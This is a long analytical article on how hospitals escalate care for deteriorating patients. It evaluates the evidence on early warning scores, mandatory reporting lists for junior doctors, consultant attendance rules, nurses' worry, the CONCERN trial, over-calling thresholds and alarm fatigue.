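Electronic records may help more when someone other than the ward nurse looks at them. At one of the trusts in the 2024 study, the outreach team ranked patients across the hospital by score. One of its nurses said they found a patient with a high score whom nobody had referred about once a shift. Sometimes there was a good reason, such as palliative care, but the team could check without waiting for a call.

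Hospitals are still auditing these problems. *Audit on the Appropriateness of Monitoring Frequencies and Clinical Escalation* (Jacobs, Ko and colleagues, 2025) examined 476 NEWS2 entries from only nine patients on an Essex psychiatric ward for older people. *Re-Audit of the Monitoring of National Early Warning Scores 2 (NEWS2)* (Javaid, Brace and colleagues, 2026) reviewed charts for 35 patients on two wards in Stoke-on-Trent where a first audit had found gaps in documentation and escalation. Between the two audits, the trust had moved more of its recording onto computers and standardised its procedures, and an audit of this kind can't separate the effects of those changes.

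## Do written lists of reportable events change what junior doctors report?

The nurses in PRONTO had to measure a patient's vital signs to find out whether a call was due. Some hospitals also require calls about events that the staff involved can hardly overlook, such as an unplanned blood transfusion or a move to intensive care. A junior doctor must report the event to the senior doctor responsible for the patient, even if everything is under control. In American hospitals, the junior is a resident, a qualified doctor training in a specialty, and the senior is an attending physician. In British hospitals, the junior is a trainee or registrar and the senior is a consultant.

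A list of events can't replace an early warning score, because by the time a surgical patient suddenly needs a breathing tube, they are already seriously ill. Reporting the event is meant to involve the responsible specialist in deciding what happens next.

### What residents left out

MDedge's *Explicit Guidelines Improve Resident-Attending Communication* describes how a Harvard research group came to study these calls. The group had reviewed 444 malpractice claims and found 60 in which a communication breakdown harmed a patient. In 58% of the breakdowns, it was unclear who was responsible for passing on the information. But malpractice claims are an unusual sample, since most harmed patients never sue.

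ElBardissi and colleagues (2009), in *Communication practices on 4 Harvard surgical services*, studied ordinary care instead. They chose surgical services at random in four teaching hospitals and asked residents whether any of a set of critical events had happened and, if so, whether they had told the attending surgeon. The residents had not told the attending about 26 of 80 events (33%). When they did call, every attending was receptive, including those covering for a colleague. The conversation changed the patient's treatment in 18 of 54 cases (33%).

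Residents believed that safe care did not require a call in 61 of the 80 events. The 18 changes in treatment that followed calls don't show that these judgments were often wrong, because all 18 could have been among the 19 events for which residents did think a call was necessary. At least 35 of the 54 calls must have been about events that the resident thought did not require one, so many residents were already calling out of habit or courtesy.

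The weekend results are more worrying. Attendings visited their patients on only 42% of the sampled weekend days, and 21% of patients went two days or more without a visit. When attendings did visit, they changed the resident's plan 46% of the time. Residents did not discuss 16% of weekend patients with an attending, and this share varied widely between surgical services. The variation suggests that each service had its own custom about what to report, which a written rule might change.

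### The agreed list

Representatives of the four hospitals then wrote a common rule, in a project that their malpractice insurers organised. According to MDedge, residents had to notify the attending, at any hour and on any day, of:

- a patient's admission, discharge or visit to an emergency department;
- a move into or out of intensive care;
- an unplanned intubation (putting in a breathing tube), a cardiac arrest, a new abnormal heart rhythm or unstable circulation;
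- a significant neurological change or a major wound complication;
- an unplanned blood transfusion;
- an invasive procedure or operation;
- an error in medication or treatment that made some intervention necessary;
- any concern of the trainee's own, or a request from a nurse or another doctor to contact the attending.

Each specialty helped define what counted as significant because, as the researcher Caprice Greenberg explained, a urologist and a neurosurgeon care about different things. The last item resembles the worry criterion on the MERIT list. It also lets a nurse involve the attending when the resident sees no need.

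Arriaga, Elbardissi and colleagues (2011) tested the new rule in *A Policy-based Intervention for the Reduction of Communication Breakdowns in Inpatient Surgical Care*. The departments taught it to their residents, gave them a pocket card and reminded them periodically. In a repeat audit, residents failed to report 1 of 47 critical events (2%), compared with 26 of 80 before. The share of weekend patients who had gone more than 24 hours without a visit from an attending fell from 61% to 33%.

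### How reliable is the fall from 33% to 2%?

A fall that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, though with only 47 events the true rate afterwards could plausibly be as high as 11%. The two studies don't confirm each other, because the 80 events "before" the list are the ones ElBardissi and colleagues had already counted. The 2011 abstract also gives a total of 211 critical events, 84 more than the two audits combined.

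A bigger problem is that the 2009 survey relied on residents to say which events had happened. If the later audit did the same, a resident who had broken the new rule had a reason not to mention the event. Comparing the residents' answers with records of transfusions and intensive care transfers would have shown whether this happened. The 2009 researchers had a better check on weekend visits, because they interviewed patients and read their charts, and visits improved much less than calls did. But visiting the hospital on a Sunday takes far more effort than calling, so both results could be accurate.

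The study also had no control group, and the hospitals might have improved anyway, as the control hospitals in MERIT did. They probably would not have gone from 33% to 2% without any new policy, but the list may not explain the whole change. The residents also had training, cards and reminders, and they may have known that someone would check. AHRQ PSNet's *A policy-based intervention for the reduction of communication breakdowns in inpatient surgical* (2017) notes that an editorial published with the study stressed the value of simply setting clear expectations. That is plausible, but the study can't separate the effect of the expectations from that of the reminders. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* says that safety specialists usually regard a change of policy as a fairly weak remedy.

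In PRONTO, by contrast, months of expert help did little to make nurses call. The Harvard residents had an easier task, because they had to report a few conspicuous events to a surgeon they knew, while the nurses had to act on frequent abnormal readings, many of which probably seemed minor. PRONTO also counted only calls recorded in patients' notes, which is a stricter test than asking staff. The Harvard result is therefore good evidence that residents will follow a short list of obvious events, but it doesn't show that a pocket card would get nurses to call about every high score.

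Neither Harvard study measured whether patients did better. Arriaga and colleagues report that calls made under the new rule changed the patient's treatment in about a third of cases. With the list, residents would report about 78 of every 80 events, compared with 54 before. If none of the 24 extra calls had changed treatment, the share that did would have fallen from 33% to 23%. It stayed near a third, which suggests that some of the extra calls were useful. However, there were only 46 calls after the change, so the gap between 23% and 33% is about five cases. A change of treatment also isn't always an improvement.

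### Informing a senior and asking for help

Informing a senior is different from asking for help. A resident who calls at three in the morning to ask for help is admitting that she can't manage alone, and she has to explain why. If a rule requires her to report every unplanned transfusion, she can call, describe the patient and her plan, and be done in two minutes. She doesn't have to decide whether the case is serious enough to wake someone, and the attending has no grounds to complain about being woken.

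In Greenberg's account, attendings were willing to take calls, but residents "either felt unempowered to call or they felt that it wasn't necessary". A written list addresses both reasons, because it gives the resident permission to call and requires her to do so even if she thinks the call is unnecessary. Hierarchy and fear of criticism, which also keep nurses from calling, should matter less for the same reason.

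A list also helps the attending interpret a night without calls. Without a list, such a night could mean that nothing happened or that the resident dealt with emergencies alone. If residents reliably follow the list, the attending can assume that no patient has had a cardiac arrest or gone to intensive care.

When a trainee calls with information, the senior may not realise that the call is also a request to come. *Safe Staffing Levels*, a maternity and gynaecology policy from Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust (2026), therefore tells trainees to ask for attendance in "clear, precise terms" and record the request in the notes.

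### When a consultant must come to the labour ward

British maternity units go further and require the consultant to attend. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists lists the situations that require this in a workforce document, *Roles and Responsibilities of the Consultant providing acute care in obstetrics and gynaecology*. Hospitals write their own attendance policies, and the examples below come from Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust's *Obstetric & Anaesthetic Consultant Presence in Delivery Suite/Obstetric Theatre* (2026).

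| What the consultant must do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Attend, however experienced the doctor present | Eclampsia (seizures linked to high blood pressure in pregnancy); collapse of the mother; caesarean before 28 weeks; continuing bleeding of more than 2 litres after birth, once staff have started the emergency protocol; return to theatre; an early warning score suggesting that the patient will probably need high dependency or intensive care |
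| Attend, unless the most senior doctor present has documented proof of competence | Vaginal breech or twin birth; continuing bleeding of more than 1.5 litres; attempted birth with instruments such as forceps; caesarean before 32 weeks; repair of a third-degree tear |
| Discuss the case | Labour before 28 weeks; difficulty delivering the baby; a death of a mother in the unit |

The policy lists several problems at two levels of severity. For example, a registrar with proof of competence can do a caesarean at 30 weeks without the consultant present, but not at 27 weeks. Even a competent registrar should agree with the consultant in advance whether she will inform the consultant before starting. The policy therefore treats informing and attending as separate duties, and only the consultant's attendance depends on the registrar's skill.

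The consultant must also come if staff disagree about how to manage a patient, if the unit has to open a second operating theatre, or if anyone asks. Senior midwives can ring the consultant without going through the registrar, which the trust calls a "jump call". A Scottish guideline, Wilson's *Indications for Obstetric Consultant Attendance in Maternity Unit*, adds cases in which several factors together make a birth harder. Without a provision like that, a list of separate situations can miss such combinations, as calling criteria can.

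Rules on when a consultant must attend differ between places. NHS Wales's *Trigger list for Consultant presence on the labour ward* requires a consultant, however experienced the doctor present, when bleeding continues past 1.5 litres and staff have started the emergency protocol. If a woman has lost 1.7 litres and is still bleeding, a registrar in Worcester with proof of competence could treat her without a consultant, but the Welsh list would require one.

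Strict attendance rules can also delay treatment. Between 9pm and 8am, the Worcester consultant may be up to 30 minutes away, which is too long to wait when a patient is bleeding heavily. In February 2026 the trust amended its policy so that, in a life-threatening emergency, a competent senior doctor who has spoken to the consultant may go ahead alone, but must record the decision.

### Do consultants attend?

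English hospitals have a financial reason to say that written lists change what junior doctors report. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, runs a scheme in which each maternity trust pays an extra 10% on its contribution to maternity claims cover and gets this money back if it meets ten safety requirements. The rules for the scheme's seventh year, reproduced in the board papers of WUTH, a hospital trust in Wirral, require a trust to show full compliance with the College's attendance list in an audit of any three-month period.

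WUTH reported 100% consultant attendance for April 2025, and WCHC's *Maternity Report appendics Dec 2025* (2025) gives the same figure. Neither document gives the number of cases. WUTH also reported no stillbirths and no bleeds of more than 1.5 litres that month, so the audit could not have tested the rules for those emergencies. The scheme lets a trust choose which three months to audit, and NHS Resolution examines the supporting evidence only if it asks for it. Consultants may well attend nearly every time, but an unchecked figure of 100% is weak evidence that they do when money depends on it.

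It is also unclear how much a consultant's presence improves the outcome. The few studies of 24-hour consultant presence on the labour ward compared different periods at a single hospital and give no reliable answer. In *Maternity (Perinatal) Incentive Scheme Year 8* (2026), NHS Resolution says it wants to move beyond checking compliance with processes and measure improvements in safety for women and babies. For attendance, that would mean measuring whether mothers and babies do better when the consultant comes.

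### Do trainees lose independence?

Trainees who must report every serious event, or who always have a consultant beside them in an emergency, may not learn to make decisions themselves. This is a reasonable worry, because a doctor who never manages an emergency alone as a trainee may have to do so for the first time as a consultant. The evidence here doesn't show whether trainees become less independent, because the Harvard researchers measured calls and visits, not residents' skill or confidence, and the attendance audits cover only whether the consultant came.

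The risk probably depends on what the rule requires. A resident who only has to inform the attending can make a plan first and then describe it. In two-thirds of the Harvard conversations, the attending left the treatment unchanged, so the resident lost little more than the time it took to call. A resident who has to get permission first, or work with a senior doctor in the room, makes less of the decision alone.

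Hospitals can relax these requirements as trainees gain experience. In Worcester, a consultant must approve nearly all emergency gynaecological operations before staff put them on the theatre list. When trainees in their third to fifth years of specialty training operate, a consultant must also be in the theatre department or available there for most operations. In the sixth and seventh years, trainees with enough skill can operate without a consultant present, but they must still tell the consultant when the patient goes to theatre. Christchurch Women's Hospital's *Registrar Supervision* (2018) restricts unsupervised work to tasks that the registrar, or a supervising registrar, is formally approved to do, and requires registrars to call the specialist whenever they are uncomfortable.

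Such a system depends on assessing trainees promptly and keeping the records up to date. If nobody has assessed a capable registrar's breech births, the consultant has to come in for each one. But a consultant who attends doesn't have to take over. The Worcestershire policy describes obstetrics as a specialty learned by apprenticeship, and gives teaching as one reason for the consultant to be there. The consultant meets the attendance rule whether they deliver the baby or let the registrar do it, so an audit of attendance can't show how much practice trainees are getting.

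## What does clinical judgement add to a score?

The MERIT list and NEWS2 both let a nurse call because she is worried, even if the patient's readings don't require it. Some hospitals have also let nurses cancel a call by lowering a score they think is misleading. A group of American researchers has tried using software to estimate how worried nurses are from the way they keep a patient's records.

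Letting nurses add calls to those a score triggers catches more deteriorating patients but also produces more unnecessary calls, while letting them cancel calls does the opposite. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients are going to deteriorate, and a score flags 33 of them along with 90 patients who would have been fine. If nurses could also call about unflagged patients who worried them, they might catch 10 of the 17 that the score missed and make 60 more unnecessary calls. If they could cancel calls instead, they might correctly cancel 45 of the 90 unnecessary ones and wrongly cancel 3 of the 33 that patients needed.

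| Rule | Deteriorating patients with a call (of 50) | Other patients with a call (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 33 | 90 |
| Nurses can add calls | 43 | 150 |
| Nurses can cancel calls | 30 | 45 |

The numbers are invented, but real ones would change in the same directions. Sensitivity can't fall if nurses can only add calls, so poor judgement mainly creates extra work. If they can only cancel calls, sensitivity can't rise, and every deteriorating patient they misjudge is one the score had flagged. A hospital therefore needs better evidence about its nurses' judgement before letting them cancel calls than before letting them add calls.

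### What worries nurses

Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) explain in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* that hospitals have treated nurses' worry in different ways. In some, worry is enough to call the emergency team. In others, it only adds points to a total, so a nurse can't get help until the patient's vital signs have also begun to change. Some systems leave worry out, and a nurse may struggle to get help without abnormal readings.

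Douw and colleagues reviewed 18 studies to find out what makes nurses worry. They reduced 170 descriptions to 37 signs in ten groups. Four of the groups are changes in breathing, circulation, temperature and mental state, which overlap with what a score measures. The others are agitation, pain, a failure to recover as expected, the patient's own feeling of being unwell, the nurse's impression that the patient looks wrong, and the nurse's conviction that something is wrong when she or he can't explain why. The last two were the most common, each appearing in 11 studies.

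Many of these signs earn no points in NEWS2. Nurses noticed patients who had cold feet, looked a little paler than the day before, pressed the buzzer more often or couldn't get comfortable in bed or in a chair. They also noticed when a patient needed more and more oxygen to keep the same saturation. Nurses could become worried before any vital sign changed, though most of the studies that mentioned vital signs described nurses reacting to small changes in them.

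Nurses often mentioned gut feeling in interviews, but it was absent from the five studies that analysed actual calls made out of worry. The reasons in those studies were more concrete, such as chest pain, bleeding or breathlessness. Before they ring, nurses may look for a reason that the team will accept, or they may seldom call on a feeling alone. In either case, nurses often seem to use the worry criterion to report recognisable warning signs that the list leaves out.

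The review can't show how often worry is justified, because its studies mostly asked nurses how they had recognised a deteriorating patient or examined calls they had already made. A nurse is likely to remember feeling uneasy before a patient collapsed and forget feeling the same about a patient who went home the next day. Douw and colleagues also say it was unclear whether including worry as a criterion improved patients' outcomes.

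Later research followed patients forward in time, which avoids the problem of selective memory. *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score* (Langkjaer, Bundgaard and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2016 study of surgical wards by Douw's group and a 2019 study by Romero-Brufau and colleagues, which found that nurses' worry predicts deterioration within 24 hours. But worry can predict deterioration without adding anything to a score. If a nurse is worried about a patient who already scores 8, the rule requires a call anyway. The worry criterion helps only when a nurse is worried about a patient below the threshold, so the important figure is how many of those patients deteriorate.

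### Judgement without a score

An ambulance study gives some idea of how well clinicians do without a score. Fullerton and colleagues (2012) reported on 3,057 British ambulance patients, in work summarised by Naylor, Dicker and colleagues (2025) in *Use of prehospital early warning scores to predict short‐term mortality*. Fullerton's team counted a crew as having judged a patient seriously ill if it had alerted the hospital before arriving. They checked whether the patient died within 24 hours or needed urgent care such as an immediate operation or a bed in intensive care.

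The crews' judgement had a sensitivity of 62% (95% confidence interval 51% to 73%) and a specificity of 94%. Judging by the width of the sensitivity interval, only about 75 patients had one of these events. On that estimate, crews missed nearly 30 of them and gave warnings for about 180 patients who had no such event. Adding MEWS to the crews' judgement detected more of the seriously ill patients but reduced specificity, as a second reason to raise the alarm usually does.

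These figures probably understate how well the crews recognised serious illness. A crew might know that a patient was very ill and still not ring ahead, perhaps because the hospital was two minutes away. Crews also see a patient only briefly, while a ward nurse may have looked after the same person for three days. In the earlier emergency department comparison, clinical judgement did about as well as the best score.

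Ward nurses, by contrast, may not have the facts they need to judge. Langkjaer and colleagues cite a study of Danish wards before the introduction of NEWS, in which one patient in five developed abnormal vital signs. These patients were three times as likely to die within 30 days, and nurses didn't know about the abnormal signs in half of them. Some of the benefit of a score may be that someone has to visit the patient and take the readings. While measuring a patient's blood pressure, a nurse on one Danish ward asked how he was and learnt that he had slept badly and was in pain after his operation.

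### Letting nurses change the score

Danish researchers tested whether nurses could safely override a patient's score. In the Individual Early Warning Score (I-EWS), a nurse calculates NEWS in the usual way and can then subtract up to 4 points or add up to 6. On the British chart, this could lower a score of 8 to 4, at which a nurse decides whether to escalate, or raise a score of 1 to 7, which requires an emergency assessment. Each ward's managers set their own rules for when nurses could adjust scores.

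*Clinical assessment as a part of an early warning score* (Nielsen, Langkjær and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of I-EWS at eight hospitals between October 2018 and September 2019. The researchers randomly assigned each hospital to start with either I-EWS or ordinary NEWS and then switch to the other. The trial covered 90,964 adults who stayed more than 24 hours. Because the score determines how soon a patient needs another check, the researchers hoped I-EWS would let nurses take fewer routine measurements without more patients dying.

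| | I-EWS | NEWS |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 46,470 | 44,494 |
| Deaths within 30 days | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Scorings per patient per day | 3.10 | 3.14 |

This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is acceptably close to the old one. Before the trial, researchers choose a margin, the most extra harm they will tolerate. The new method passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference is below that margin. Nielsen and colleagues set it at 0.5 percentage points, or five extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The estimated difference was 0.22 points, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.48, so I-EWS passed by 0.02 points.

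Passing therefore doesn't show that I-EWS is as safe as NEWS. The best estimate is about 100 extra deaths among the 46,470 patients in the I-EWS group, with an interval from about 20 fewer to more than 220 extra. The result is compatible with no difference, but most of the interval represents extra deaths.

The margin was also very wide. If a good calling system saves one life in about 4,200 admissions, as estimated earlier from MERIT, a margin of one extra death per 200 patients is about 20 times the system's whole benefit, so a change that made the score useless could still have passed. Nurses saved 0.04 scorings per patient per day, or one set of observations a day on a ward of 25 patients. Few hospitals would knowingly risk several extra deaths per 1,000 patients to save so little work.

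How often nurses changed scores also matters. When staff ignore a new method, the trial groups become more alike, which makes a benefit harder to detect but non-inferiority easier to show. A ward in the I-EWS group where nobody changes a score is still using NEWS, and Langkjaer and colleagues found some wards like this when they observed nurses during the trial.

Two subgroups did worse with I-EWS. One was patients at the hospitals that used I-EWS in autumn and winter. The season probably explains this, since those hospitals used NEWS in the warmer months, when fewer people die. The other was surgical patients, and Nielsen and colleagues advise caution in using I-EWS for them. A difference in one subgroup can easily be due to chance, but this one has a plausible explanation, because after an operation a nurse can dismiss a fast pulse as pain and a mild fever as normal healing. A nurse might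 lower the score of the woman who scored 6 two days after surgery, for example, even though she might be bleeding.

### How nurses used their freedom

Langkjaer and colleagues spent 180 hours with 32 nurses on 15 wards in six Danish hospitals, watching how they used both versions of the score. One surgical nurse raised a patient's score because it was an easy way to let her colleagues and the doctor know she was worried. A nurse on another ward took 2 points off the score of a patient with a chronic illness, so that she no longer had to call the doctor. She said I-EWS had saved her from many calls she considered a waste of time.

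Other nurses refused to change scores at all. A nurse on an orthopaedic ward feared being held responsible if he lowered a score and the patient got worse before the next check. The rule protects nurses who follow the chart, but lowering a score under I-EWS is the nurse's own decision.

The visits also suggest why the number of measurements hardly fell. Nurses often took more observations than the protocol required, for instance in the morning or when a patient worried them, and some wards had fixed hours for them. Lowering a score saves no work if the nurse would have checked the patient at the same time anyway.

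On some wards, busy nurses left the scoring to nursing students or healthcare assistants. This is a particular problem for I-EWS, which depends on an experienced person seeing the patient. A student may take the readings without being able to interpret them, so the nurse who could interpret them sees only a number on a screen. One nurse in an emergency department said she learned little from the electronic record until she had seen the patient herself.

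With I-EWS, a nurse who adjusts a score has to enter the adjustment in the record, so a colleague can at least see that she made a decision and question it. That is one advantage over the informal ways in which nurses already overrule a score. On a neurology ward where many patients had high scores, a nurse said that staff were used to acute illness and weren't nervous about it. Nurses used to such patients sometimes dealt with a high score without involving a doctor.

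### Reading concern from the record

A nurse who is worried about a patient often checks on them more frequently and writes more in the notes, even if she doesn't call anyone. Doctors may never notice. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* points out that nurses could circle a reading in red on a paper chart or put a coloured sheet at the front, but electronic records have no equally visible signal. The paper introduces the model behind CONCERN, an American system that looks for signs of worry in nurses' record-keeping and shows the result to the whole team.

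*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) gives two examples of what the model detects. A nurse may take a patient's vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy requires them only every six. Or she may withhold a dose of metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is about 60 when it is usually about 90. NEWS2 would give no points for a pulse of 60, which is normal for most people, but the nurse's decision to withhold the drug adds information that the reading alone doesn't provide.

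Every hour, the software analyses the past 24 hours of each patient's records and marks the patient green, yellow or red on the list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. The designers aimed to mark only 2–3% of patients red and 20–25% yellow, to avoid wearing staff out (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*). In tests on old records, the model was about as accurate as MEWS but identified deterioration 42 hours earlier.

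The trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, randomly assigned 37 hospital units to show the colours and 37 to carry on as usual. The units were general wards and intensive care units at four hospitals in the north-eastern United States, and each hospital took part for a year between October 2020 and October 2022. The rules for calling a doctor or an emergency team were the same in both groups, so CONCERN could draw extra attention to a patient but didn't cancel any call the hospital already required.

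The table gives the results from *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024). A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in two groups, and a ratio below 1 means events were less frequent in the units with CONCERN.

| First event in hospital | CONCERN (33,024 admissions) | Usual care (27,869 admissions) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
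|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.37%) | 128 (0.46%) | 0.84 (0.66–1.08) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
| Unplanned move to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |

The risk of death was about a third lower with CONCERN, or one fewer death for every 250 patients according to NEJM's summary of the published trial. Unplanned moves to intensive care rose by a quarter, which may be a good sign, because doctors who learn of a problem earlier may move the patient while treatment can still help. Hospital stays were also shorter, by about 4% according to the corrected figure in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026). The 2024 preprint had reported 11.2%.

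The fall in deaths is hard to interpret because the trial seems to have counted only each patient's first event. In both groups, the counts for the four kinds of event and for patients discharged alive add up exactly to the number of admissions. A patient who moved to intensive care unexpectedly and died there a week later would therefore count as a move, not a death. Since CONCERN led to more of these moves, it could have reduced recorded deaths even if no fewer patients died.

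That effect probably can't explain the whole result. If the CONCERN units had matched the usual-care units' rates, they would have had about 133 more deaths and 58 fewer moves to intensive care. Even if all 58 extra patients moved to intensive care had died, more than half of the difference in deaths would remain. But the figures don't show how much total hospital deaths fell, which a hospital deciding whether to buy the system would most want to know.

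The trial also excluded patients who received an order not to resuscitate before any of the events it counted. If a yellow or red mark led doctors to discuss resuscitation sooner, more dying patients would have been excluded from the CONCERN group before they died. This is a realistic possibility because rapid response teams often prompt decisions about resuscitation, but the published counts don't show how often it happened.

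Differences between the units are a less serious concern. The usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group had nine, and patients in intensive care are more likely to die. Usual-care patients also had slightly more long-term illnesses. Rossetti and colleagues adjusted for both, and the hazard ratio barely changed, from 0.636 to 0.644.

A reduction of a third would be surprising for a coloured mark that doesn't require anyone to act. Other trials that only added an alert found no clear benefit. Yin and colleagues pooled randomised trials of predictive models outside intensive care and estimated an odds ratio for death of 1.22, with an interval from 0.61 to 2.31. They had very low confidence in that estimate, and it doesn't include CONCERN, so it doesn't contradict the trial. CONCERN may have done better because it gave doctors new information early. It also means that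 a nurse who fears criticism doesn't have to decide to ring. Still, the result needs repeating in other hospitals, with all deaths counted.

Wider use could also change the behaviour the model relies on. Nurses who learn that extra notes turn a patient yellow might write more of them to get a doctor's attention. Rossetti and colleagues anticipated that record-keeping might change and planned to update the model every three months, but after an interim check they decided to keep the same version throughout. Short staffing could cause the opposite problem. If a nurse has no time for extra checks on a patient who worries her, the records will show less of her concern, and the patient may stay green.

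## What happens when the threshold calls too often?

The designers of CONCERN kept red marks rare to avoid wearing staff out. A hospital makes a similar choice when it sets the trigger threshold for an early warning score. A threshold that is too low causes over-calling, meaning calls or alerts for patients who turn out to need no change in care.

Over-calling is hard to avoid because few patients deteriorate on any given day. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and compare two thresholds with invented but realistic accuracy.

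| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 50% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| Deteriorating patients flagged (of 10) | 7 | 5 |
| Deteriorating patients missed | 3 | 5 |
| Other patients flagged (of 990) | 99 | about 30 |
| Reviews per deteriorating patient found | about 15 | about 7 |

Even at a specificity of 90%, the score wrongly flags 99 of the 990 patients who don't deteriorate, far more than the seven it correctly flags. The lower threshold finds two more deteriorating patients than the higher one but requires about 71 more reviews, or roughly 35 for each extra patient found. A hospital thinking of lowering its threshold should consider that figure rather than the average of 15 reviews per deteriorating patient found.

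On a unit with sicker patients, a much smaller share of the same score's calls would be false alarms. If 100 of the 1,000 patients were going to deteriorate, the lower threshold would flag 70 of them and 90 others, so nearly half the reviews would be for patients who were going to deteriorate.

### NEWS2 in a Birmingham hospital

*Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* (Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many alerts NEWS2 would produce across a 1,269-bed hospital. Nurses recorded NEWS2, but the hospital's alerts still came from an older score, so responses to NEWS2 itself did little to change what happened to patients. The study excludes patients in intensive care. It also excludes those with a decision not to attempt resuscitation, because doctors would rarely move them to intensive care.

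The study used the first score of each patient's day to imitate a routine check that might reveal a new problem. Of these 258,678 scores, only 580 (0.22%) came in the 24 hours before a death or an unplanned move to intensive care. The second and third columns below use these first scores. The last two columns show how many alerts staff would get if every score at the threshold set one off, and if each patient could set off only one a day.

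| NEWS2 threshold | Sensitivity | Reviews per event found | Alerts per 100 patients a day, all scores | Alerts per 100 patients a day, one per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 26.4% | 25 | 12.9 | 4.1 |
| 5 or more | 46.2% | 52 | 37.6 | 12.3 |
| 5 or more, or 3 in any one sign | 49.7% | 76 | 52.9 | 19.3 |
| 3 or more | 66.0% | 141 | 117.6 | 39.6 |

On a ward with 25 such patients, a threshold of 5 would produce about nine alerts a day, while a death or unplanned move to intensive care would happen about once every 18 days. Staff would get around 170 alerts for each event.

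Lowering the threshold from 7 to 5 found 115 more events but required 9,969 more reviews, or 87 per extra event. Adding the rule that a score of 3 on any one sign triggers a review found only 20 more events, with about 400 extra reviews for each. On the geriatric ward discussed earlier, that kind of rule produced about 14 extra alerts per extra event, perhaps partly because frail older patients deteriorate more often.

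A sensitivity of 46% is well below the 67% Smith and colleagues found in Portsmouth for a NEWS of 5. Much of the difference probably comes from the method. The Portsmouth study used every set of readings, and nurses take more readings from patients they already know are ill. In Birmingham, nurses took an average of nine sets in the day before an event, compared with 4.5 on an ordinary day. Excluding patients with resuscitation decisions also matters, because they accounted for 88% of the deaths outside intensive care. As in Portsmouth, a later score could still catch some of the events the first one missed.

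Pankhurst and colleagues also estimated the staff needed. If each review took an hour, as in a Dutch study of a rapid response team on a surgical ward, answering every score of 5 or more would take 7.8 full-time clinicians per 100 patients, or 2.6 if each patient had only one review a day. A ward doctor returning to a patient she saw two hours ago might need only five minutes, so 7.8 is probably too high. Even 2.6 is a lot of clinicians for a hospital to find.

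### Alerts that nurses ignored

In *Minimal Impact of Implemented Early Warning Score and Best Practice Alert*, Bedoya and colleagues (2019) studied such alerts in 85,322 patients at two North Carolina hospitals, one of them Duke's academic hospital. The alerts went to the patient's own nurse and brought no clear change in deaths or transfers to intensive care.

The software produced 175,357 alerts. An event followed within 12 hours of 2.2% of alerts at the academic hospital and 7.4% at the community hospital. Bedoya and colleagues conclude that frontline nurses "generally ignored" the score, though this is a judgement and not a count of dismissed alerts. According to Scott and colleagues, Duke had trained its nurses in how to respond and held regular meetings afterwards to reinforce the training.

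False alerts probably don't fully explain the failure, because the community hospital's alerts were over three times as accurate and outcomes there didn't clearly change either. The adjusted hazard ratios were 0.94 at the academic hospital and 0.90 at the community one, with intervals that include a modest benefit at both. Another likely reason is that the alerts went to the patient's own nurse, who often already knew the patient was ill, so even a correct alert was often a nuisance.

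When Torbay Hospital in Britain adopted NEWS, many more patients met the threshold for escalation, and staff thought much of the increase unwarranted. Mylrea Lowndes, Mercer and Robinson (2014), in *Abandoning the National Early Warning Score in our district general hospital*, describe a "potentially dangerous lack of faith" in the score. They rescored the 46 patients whom NEWS had classed as high risk in a one-off audit. For this they used ViEWS, the score on which NEWS was based, with the hospital's own thresholds. Ten patients were no longer classed as high risk. The doctors had no clinical concerns about those ten, but that was their own impression, and ten patients are too few to show that the change was safe.

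### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue occurs when people respond to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after exposure to many that needed no action. Most of the evidence comes from bedside monitors, which measure a patient continuously and sound automatically.

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm recorded from 77 intensive care beds at a San Francisco hospital over 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most only displayed a message on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. The study's figure is 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

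Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. A patient brushing their teeth can disturb the signal enough to set off an alarm for a lethal rhythm. Correct alarms may not need action either. Of 168 alarms that correctly identified ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

Drew and colleagues also describe a death at an American hospital that the press reported in 2010. The monitor gave several alarms for a slow heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

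One death can't show how alarms affect nurses in general. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) used video to time nurses' responses to alarms at a children's hospital. Nurses responded more slowly to a patient's alarm when they had recently had more alarms from that patient that needed no action. The Hospitalist's *99% of Medical-Device Monitoring Alerts Not Actionable* (2015) reports that almost no alarms on the general wards needed action.

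This was an exploratory study, too small to adjust for several other factors at once. Nurses may have responded more slowly because of fatigue, or because a nurse who has just found a loose sensor on a child's finger has good reason not to hurry when the same alarm sounds again.

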